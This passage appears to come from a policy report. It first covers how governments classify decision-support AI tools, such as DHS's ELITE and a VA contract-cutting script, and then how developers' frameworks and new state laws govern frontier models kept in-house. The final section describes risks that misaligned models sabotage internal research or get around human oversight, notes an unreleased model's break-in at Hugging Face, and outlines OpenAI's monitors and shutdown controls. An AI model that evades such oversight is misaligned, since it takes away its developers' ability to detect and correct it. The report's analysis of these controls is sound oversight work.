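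Canada's directive also has a gap, because its coverage depends on the institution. The Dutch model belonged to a tax authority that also paid benefits. The Canada Revenue Agency likewise pays Canada's main child benefit, but the directive doesn't cover it. Similarly, M-25-21 binds federal agencies, so it doesn't cover Michigan's unemployment agency, which belongs to the state.

The American entries for the two Dutch models are uncertain because the models selected people for checks, while staff made the decision on benefits. There is a good case that the tax authority's score was a principal basis for an action, since selection alone delayed payment on a new application. Smart Check's flags led to an investigation, which an agency might not regard as a significant effect. Its trial might also have qualified for the exemption for pilots.

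Even if Canada's rules had applied to Robodebt, they might not have stopped it. Canada's questionnaire gives so little weight to a decision's effects that Robodebt might have reached only Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. That level does require an expert review, and a competent reviewer should have spotted the averaging error. But the Australian government might have ignored the reviewer, since it continued the scheme for three years after the public criticism.

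### Bad law, weak appeals and software

Perhaps harsh laws and weak appeals caused most of the harm, and scrutiny of the software would have missed the main problem. The Dutch parliament's inquiry supports this view. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"; Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020), blamed lawmakers, the tax authority and the courts. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, took an "all-or-nothing" approach, so a parent who made a small mistake could lose the right to childcare benefit for a long period. The government's legal advisers recommended a hardship clause in 2004, but the cabinet refused, arguing in effect that a department making so many payments had to run like a machine. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

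The inquiry had no mandate to study risk profiles, so the absence of the model from its findings is not evidence that the model was harmless. A more informative study by Dienst Toeslagen compared how staff handled 1,200 applications selected by the model and 1,200 selected in other ways. For childcare benefit, the comparison group consisted of parents who received large amounts. Excluding people the researchers had chosen because they were recognised victims, 146 of 500 parents selected by the model turned out to be victims of the scandal, as did 145 of 500 in the comparison group. Once Toeslagen had decided to check a parent, it seems to have made little difference whether a model or a simple rule had picked them.

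That result calls for some caution. Toeslagen's own employees examined the files, although two outside professors checked the method. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. Staff were also more likely to mark people for manual checks of all their future changes if the model had selected them (233 of 600 childcare cases, against 186 of 600). Above all, the study didn't examine whether the model had been right to select anyone, so it doesn't justify using a model that sent people for checks partly because they weren't Dutch.

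Policy mattered in the other two countries as well. A clerk with a calculator could have done Robodebt's averaging, and officials chose to treat an average as proof of a debt. Michigan introduced MiDAS two years after restricting eligibility for unemployment benefits, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). Steve Gray, who exposed the program's flaws as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, said the low share of jobless people receiving benefits was no accident.

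But the software can be at fault as well as the law, because the two affect different parts of expected harm. The law and the appeals system largely determine severity, such as whether a mistake costs a family €200 or a whole year's benefit. The software helps determine how many people an agency pursues, who they are and how often it is wrong about them. MiDAS produced about 1,800 fraud findings a month that no employee had reviewed. If the agency had needed to pay an investigator to examine each one, it would probably have made fewer, and the state's review suggests a smaller share would have been wrong.

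Scrutiny therefore has to cover both the program and what happens to people after it produces a result. Even if an auditor had removed nationality from the Dutch model in 2013 and made its scores perfectly accurate, a family with a small paperwork error could still have lost its entire benefit under the all-or-nothing approach.

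## Do tools that only inform a decision escape scrutiny?

A tool that only informs a decision can still determine much of the outcome before a person starts to decide. The Dutch risk model selected benefit applications for staff to check, and staff made any decision to refuse. Many AI systems in government and business support decisions in this way, and the organisations that use them often argue that the systems need little scrutiny because a person decides. Rules such as Article 6(3) of the AI Act apply that reasoning to minor tasks.

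### Shaping a decision without making it

An enabling tool can affect which cases a person sees, the order in which they come up and the facts in each file.

Suppose a council receives 1,000 applications for a grant and has time to read 100. Two hundred applicants deserve the grant, half from the north of the town and half from the south. A program picks 100 applications for an officer to read. All 100 applicants are deserving, but 80 come from the north and 20 from the south. The officer reads every file with care and correctly approves them all, but the south still gets only a fifth of the grants.

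An audit of the officer's decisions would find no mistakes. A human reviewer can reject a case that the program wrongly puts forward, but can't help a deserving applicant whom the program left out, because nobody opens the applicant's file. The 80 southerners may not even have a decision to appeal.

The order in which a tool lists cases similarly affects the outcome when the money or the working day runs out before staff reach the end of the list. An officer who reads a tool's summary instead of the full file can't notice what the summary omits.

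### Homeland Security's inventory

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its latest AI inventory on 28 January 2026. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, gives these counts:

| Classification | Uses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-impact | 55 | 23% |
| Presumed high-impact, but ruled out | 49 | 21% |
| Not high-impact | 134 | 56% |
| Total | 238 | 100% |

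The 49 uses in the middle row fall into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as law enforcement, but officials decided that their output was not a principal basis for any significant decision. For most of them, DHS said the technology only supported decisions, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Many belong to Customs and Border Protection or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

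DHS puts a larger share of its uses in the top tier than the government as a whole, but it also does far more police work than most departments. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 86 law enforcement uses. DHS classed 35 of them as high-impact, and the other 51 don't have to meet the minimum practices.

This reasoning predates the current rules. Just Security reports that DHS decided earlier systems did not affect rights because a person reviewed their output, even though the output might be used in an investigation or prosecution.

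An inventory can also be incomplete. In February 2025 the DHS inspector general reported that the department had initially omitted 66 uses from its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system.

### ELITE

The best-known of the 49 uses is ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. The data-analysis company Palantir built it for ICE, which put it into operation on 7 June 2025. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, a large language model extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, where they are often hard to read. The department says officers receive "enriched leads" that include these addresses and then decide which leads to act on.

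DHS says it left ELITE out of the high-impact tier because the AI only extracts and standardizes addresses, officers check its output before they act, and enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

Internal ICE material suggests a more powerful tool. According to 404 Media's *'ELITE'*, the app maps potential deportation targets, brings up a dossier on each person and gives a confidence score for their current address. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other sources. The score depends on where an address came from and how recent it is, according to extracts republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One example in the user guide scores 98.95 out of 100 and another scores 77.25.

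Officers described ICE's ELITE app under oath in an Oregon lawsuit over warrantless arrests. One compared it to Google Maps, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* (2026). The app mapped people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities and so could include people who had since become citizens. Testimony also described the app's leads as generally "not accurate".

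In February 2026 the judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, ordered agents in Oregon to stop arresting people without warrants unless they were likely to escape, as OPB's *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon* (2026) reported. He found that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed many farm workers lived.

The ruling concerned the arrests, not whether DHS had classified ELITE correctly. The case does not tie a particular arrest to the app either, because officers also checked licence plates at random. They followed one van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. But the testimony is good evidence that ICE used ELITE to choose where to send its officers.

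Critics say this makes the official classification absurd. Hendrix objects that DHS sees no significant effect on rights in a tool that helps ICE decide which neighbourhoods to raid. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) asks whether DHS's description of the app as address software matches how officers use it, and adds that it is unclear whether anyone can challenge the classification.

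DHS and its critics may both be describing ELITE accurately, because DHS classified the language model that reads addresses, while the critics are judging the whole app, including its map and dossiers. OMB's test applies to the output of "the AI", which lets an agency assess one component at a time. The European Commission's draft guidelines on modules would make it harder to treat the language model separately.

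The tool could still cause harm even if the narrow description is accurate. If officers visited 10,000 homes and the model got 1% of the addresses wrong, they would go to 100 wrong homes. Checking each address against the original record would catch most of these errors, but there are no public figures on how often officers do that.

DHS did class Mobile Fortify, another tool from the Oregon operation, as high-impact. The app compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. Officers used it moments before or during an arrest, several steps after ELITE. But ELITE may have affected more people, because it helped determine which towns officers went to. The high-impact label had achieved little by January 2026, when ICE was using Mobile Fortify without a finished impact assessment or a way for people to appeal.

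ELITE's audience has grown but has never included the public. In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, Loftus (2026) cites five ICE officials who said the app is standard on every deportation officer's phone. ICE had recently added more than 12,000 employees, and some of the new officers could open the app before passing a full background check. Loftus also reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment of the app. Palantir says it is only "a data processor" and plays no active part in what its customers do with the information (IBTimes UK, 2026).

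### The July 2026 revisions

DHS published a revised inventory in July 2026, months after OMB's April deadline for meeting the minimum practices. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. These are some of the changes:

| Tool | Change | Published reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customs and Border Protection's mobile identity tool for travellers | High-impact to ruled out | None |
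| Consular database of visa applicants | High-impact to ruled out | An advanced search function, not a principal basis for decisions |
| ICE's licence-plate tool | Deployed to pilot | None |
| "Answer Engine", a screening tool used by the Transportation Security Administration | Raised to high-impact | None |

The first change is the hardest to defend because Customs and Border Protection had already filled in the sections on managing the tool's risks, then erased them when it lowered the tier. The blank entry also seems not to meet M-25-21's requirement to publish a summary of reasons.

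The licence-plate tool kept its high-impact label, but it may now qualify for M-25-21's pilot exemption. DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. Without a stated reason for the change, outsiders can't tell whether ICE cut the tool back to a trial or only relabelled it. ICE also deleted the tool's risk management fields, all of which had previously been marked "in-progress".

The upgrade of Answer Engine shows that reclassification can add scrutiny. DHS described how it manages the tool's risks, but said an appeal process was "not applicable". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, disagreed because the tool could lead to someone being detained or stopped from travelling.

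In the same revision ICE retired its Hurricane Score, which rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Officers could consider the score along with many other factors, yet DHS had classed it as high-impact. That is hard to reconcile with DHS's reasoning on ELITE, which it placed in the lower tier on the grounds that other evidence and an officer's judgment were also involved.

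### A score that chose patients for extra care

Selection can do harm even when its purpose is to help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs, who could then get extra care. Programs built on this type of score affected millions of patients.

The score had two cut-offs, according to Longterm Wiki. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration in the program. The system prompted doctors for a view on patients between the 55th and 96th percentiles, but not on those below the 55th.

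The designers used past health care spending to represent how much care a person needed. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient summary of need, is available in many data sets and requires no cleaning. But it systematically understated Black patients' needs, because they had less access to care and health systems therefore spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

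Two patients might have the same four chronic illnesses, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A program that predicts cost perfectly will rank the first patient higher. Testing its predictions against actual bills would reveal no error, because the error is in the designers' choice of what to predict.

Among real patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and his co-authors calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors who could add patients to the program corrected only a small part of the bias. Patients who narrowly missed out were unlikely to complain, because few would have known about the program.

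After finding the bias, the researchers worked with the score's maker on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

US law later extended some scrutiny to tools that only inform a decision. Under a 2024 federal rule, health care providers must make reasonable efforts to identify "patient care decision support tools" that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. CustomsMobile's *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) reproduces the text as it stood in February 2026. A court has since voided other parts of the wider regulation, but the ruling concerned its definition of sex discrimination, according to HHS (2026).

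The rule might still miss a similar score. The score in the study didn't use race, so a hospital that checked the inputs only for race would have missed it, although age or sex could have brought it within the rule. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out that many tools used in health care fall outside the definition. The health department asked for comments on whether to cover tools that don't directly affect patient care but could still discriminate.

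### The Veterans Affairs contract script

In 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then run by Elon Musk, wrote a program to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list it produced. Lavingia had no experience in government or health care and finished a first version on his second day on the job. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia said that reviewing 90,000 by hand in that time was impossible.

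The script gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and prompted it to extract details such as the total value. It then prompted the model to judge whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The main criterion was whether the contract directly supported patient care.

The model made errors in both steps. It put the value of about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet services because they were several layers removed from clinical care. ProPublica's analysis of the instructions describes a flagged contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model had recorded every detail of that contract as "not found" and flagged it anyway. Each time the programmers had refined the instructions after a mistake, they were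 correcting the model for flagging too few contracts.

Lavingia said he would never recommend simply following his code's output, and that no contract was ended without human review. The department said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But some employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final choice. In an earlier round of cuts, before the script existed, staff had at most 255 characters to defend a contract.

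The evidence that the script caused cancellations is weak. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of those, or about 1%, were cancelled. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, or 0.8% of its total of about 76,000, so on these figures a flagged contract was hardly more likely to end than any other. The true number of flagged contracts that were cancelled could be much higher, because the department hadn't published a complete list. A later review by Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 cancellations, ProPublica reported, and lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to examine the role of AI.

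A tool can also miss the top tier because of its subject matter. The script's output was about contracts, and none of OMB's fifteen categories covers cancelling one. An official could class the script as office software, even though a patient might depend on the lift or blood test that a contract paid for.

### Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

People who defend these tools by saying that a human makes the decision are assuming that the human will notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested this for decades and found that people tend to follow a machine's output even when they have good reason not to, which is called automation bias.

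*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. Both groups had the gauges in front of them, but the users had come to rely on the aid to tell them when to look.

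Professional training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
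| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced readers still got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

A newer experiment is closer to the decisions that tiers are meant to cover. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates from résumés of similar quality. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too in up to 90% of cases. Some did so even when they thought little of the recommendations. The participants were online volunteers with no job to fill, so professional recruiters might behave differently.

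The results are mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This is somewhat reassuring about blind faith in machines, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch errors, because a reviewer who trusts a program as much as an experienced colleague may still accept most of its mistakes.

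Working conditions probably matter as much as psychology. An ICE agent in the Oregon case testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which leaves little time to question a lead. Human review therefore justifies lighter scrutiny only if the organisation can show that its reviewers have the time and information to disagree, and that they sometimes do. Michigan's fraud findings still contained many errors after investigators had reviewed them.

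### New York City's Local Law 144

Private firms can also decide for themselves that a tool has too little influence on decisions to be covered by a rule. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit each year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

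The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives a score 51% of the weight and an interview 49% needs an audit, but one that swaps the two percentages doesn't, although many of the same people will get the jobs.

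*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined how this worked in practice. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have had no such tool, decided that theirs fell outside the law, or ignored their duties. Outsiders could not tell which, so the researchers could not calculate a rate of compliance.

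The state comptroller then audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. In a sample of 32 companies, the city had found one possible violation and the state's auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to a summary from the comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

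The 17 cases were possible violations, and some employers may have misunderstood the rules, so these findings don't prove that employers gamed the law. But employers have an incentive to read it narrowly. An employer that says its tool counts has to pay for an audit and publish figures that a rejected candidate could use in court. It can avoid both by saying the tool doesn't count, and an inspector then has nothing to check.

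The same weakness affects the city's own systems. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), a more recent state audit found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

### The case for exceptions

Some exception for supporting tools is necessary. Without one, a search box for case files or a program that copies a name from one form to another would need an impact assessment, monitoring and an appeal process whenever it was used in a sensitive decision. One DHS face-matching tool only checks whether an uploaded photograph is suitable for a work permit card. A full review of it would take time away from reviewing Mobile Fortify.

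If DHS had kept all 49 ruled-out uses in the high-impact tier, it would have had 104 uses to manage there instead of 55. It was months late documenting safeguards for the 55. With the same number of reviewers, each use would have received about half as much attention, and reviewers might have taken longer to reach some of the most dangerous ones.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify, because a doctor might ask one to tidy an email and then to summarise a patient's history. In 2026, the VA's inspector general found that the department had created "risks for patient safety" by giving clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, FedScoop reported. An exception for office software could easily cover these tools.

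Calling a tool a "search function" doesn't settle whether it needs scrutiny either, because some search results are harder to verify than others. A search for an exact passport number returns a record that an officer can check quickly. The consular database that DHS downgraded in July also uses facial recognition to detect fraud, and a face search returns whoever looks most similar. When an officer in Oregon photographed the lead plaintiff and ran her picture through Mobile Fortify, the first search returned a possible match that he wasn't sure about, and the second returned a different person.

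## How do AI developers and the laws on them treat models kept in-house?

The AI company Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. A rule that covered only public products would not have applied to the model during those weeks. Company frameworks and several recent laws do cover this period, though most of them require less during it than at release.

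### Four stages

A safeguard can take effect at any of four stages:

- **Training:** the developer builds the model and tests successive versions, which may already run code and use other tools.
- **Internal deployment:** staff use the model for real work, such as writing software.
- **Limited release:** the developer gives access to outsiders it has chosen, such as a security firm.
- **General release:** any customer can use the model.

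The right stage depends on the threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates the threat of a malicious user who gets a model to help with an attack from that of a misaligned model that causes harm without anyone asking it to. Audience is a reasonable proxy for the danger from malicious users, since a larger audience probably includes more of them, but a poor one for the danger from misaligned models, which can act badly whoever is using them. A model used inside the company may also have access to code and servers that customers' copies can't reach.

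### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which dangerous abilities require stronger safeguards. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

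OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model it needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The requirements for High models differ by ability:

| High ability in | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Before external deployment | None listed |
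| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None listed | None listed |

The last row covers self-improvement, where a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a skilled mid-career engineer would. Such a model does most of its work inside the company, so it is odd that the table requires only security controls, such as protection against theft. Another part of the framework may fill this gap. If a High model can also carry out long tasks without human direction, OpenAI may require a separate report on safeguards against misalignment.

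OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also applies to important agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed this attention to internal deployment but called the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also objected that the framework is a weak commitment because it rarely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

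Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, still described the update as future work. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical.

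OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold in response to Astra and to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by another unreleased model. Many Astra workloads also stayed paused, but others continued because OpenAI judged that they met its new security requirements. That may have been a sensible response to preliminary evidence, but the company was writing the standard while already working on a model that might need it, and it decided for itself which work could continue.

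### Safeguards during training

OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest. For models at least as capable as one called Sol, it now monitors all evaluations that involve tools and all reinforcement learning that does, where a model is trained by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools.

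The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model's capability and access to tools trigger this monitoring, regardless of how many people use it.

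Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company no longer thought its framework suited the systems it was building. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration was for these documents to be safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

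By November OpenAI was describing its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists isolated environments for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment; and protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment for external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training runs offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has connected to the internet. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

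OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is written for regulators and explains how the company meets its obligations under California law and the EU's Code of Practice. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The governance framework sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It would not clearly cover an employee who used an unreleased model to plan an attack.

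### Anthropic's move from safety levels to risk reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

In October 2024 Anthropic made the rules for the third level, ASL-3, depend on who could use a system. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), any system open to general users had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break its safeguards. Systems limited to internal use or sufficiently trusted outsiders needed only access controls and monitoring.

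In its changelog for May 2025, Anthropic said that ASL-3 security need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat at that level came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and that the few employees who might be able to steal one added little to that threat. But the threat from models that automate AI research generally involved AI systems sabotaging work inside the company. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports using audience as a proxy for the risk of misuse, but not for the risk of sabotage.

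Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its pause commitment and turned some requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, but kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. The old policy had also given it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

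Thresholds had also become hard to apply. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that this possibility was increasingly difficult to rule out and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one assesses all its released models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Under the version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, a report must also cover an internally deployed model if Anthropic has determined that

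- the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research, and
- those risks significantly exceed the risks from models in an earlier Risk Report.

Anthropic's risk reports must cover at least any unreleased model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They don't have to cover an unreleased model merely because it is better at helping to make biological weapons, although they do cover that danger for released models.

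Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any it has publicly analysed. The 30 days run from the determination, not from the model's first use. If staff began using a model on 1 March and the company reached its conclusion on 1 April, the analysis would be due by 1 May, two months after use began.

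Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

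Williams and Freund see the reports as a real gain in openness, especially about internal models. They wrote that no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts. Version 3.0 has levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models.

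Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches a relevant capability level. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments, but only for models that reach the advanced levels for machine learning research, meaning they could greatly speed up AI research. Staff could therefore widely use a model with dangerous knowledge of biology without such a review.

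By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks of this kind. METR found that all twelve included safeguards for deployment, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight, including Anthropic's, set conditions for halting development. Anthropic's commitments to delay development now depend largely on what its competitors do.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a developer's own use of a model and has the same thresholds as OpenAI's governance framework, 50 people and $1 billion.

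The law requires each large developer to publish and comply with a framework that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's governance framework mentions only that one example, so it seems to cover internal models less broadly than the law does, though the Preparedness Framework covers some of what is missing.

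Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal-use risk, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, but developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. SB 53 doesn't require approval for either internal use or release, so a company could tell the state that an in-house model was risky and keep using it.

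In SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, while OpenAI and Anthropic also apply the word to use by their own staff. A model that only staff use can therefore count as deployed under a company's policy but not under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Maheshwari and colleagues say that both states' laws require plans for managing the risks of internal use and reports on the risks that remain.

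Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could matter more for in-house models than for public ones, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt a federal framework codifying SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup*.

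### The EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier beyond the model's current abilities. Developers therefore have to describe the next level of danger before a model reaches it, whether the model is used publicly or only in-house.

The Code's signatories also give the AI Office a report on each covered model when they place it on the market. Maheshwari and colleagues treat the Code, like the two state laws, as requiring reports on internal use. The Code has less force for a model that never leaves the company, because it is unclear whether the AI Act covers such a model.

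### Approval before release or evaluators inside the company

Members of Congress have proposed going further than the states. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

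Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Requiring a licence for release makes sense as a guard against misuse by the public, but it comes late for risks from internal use. A company that started using a model in January and applied for approval in May would have used it for four months before the regulator considered the application. If the regulator refused, the company might keep using the model in-house unless officials also used their power to block internal use. Strict licensing could also encourage companies to delay release and rely more on internal use.

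The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model before release. Its sponsors announced the plan in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would need enough expertise to understand the company's work, and the EU's AI Office has struggled to staff a less demanding job.

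OpenAI has begun a voluntary scheme in which outside organisations will assess its models and safeguards from within the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. The protocols cover on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors are likely to know more about frontier models than new government recruits would, but OpenAI can end the scheme whenever it likes. A White House group called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

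The table summarises the main requirements at each stage.

| Framework or law | Before or during internal use | At or before release | Afterwards or at regular intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards during development if Critical, or for large-scale use if High in cybersecurity | Safeguards if High | Review of safeguards that seem to be failing |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Analysis if significantly more capable | Risk Report every three to six months |
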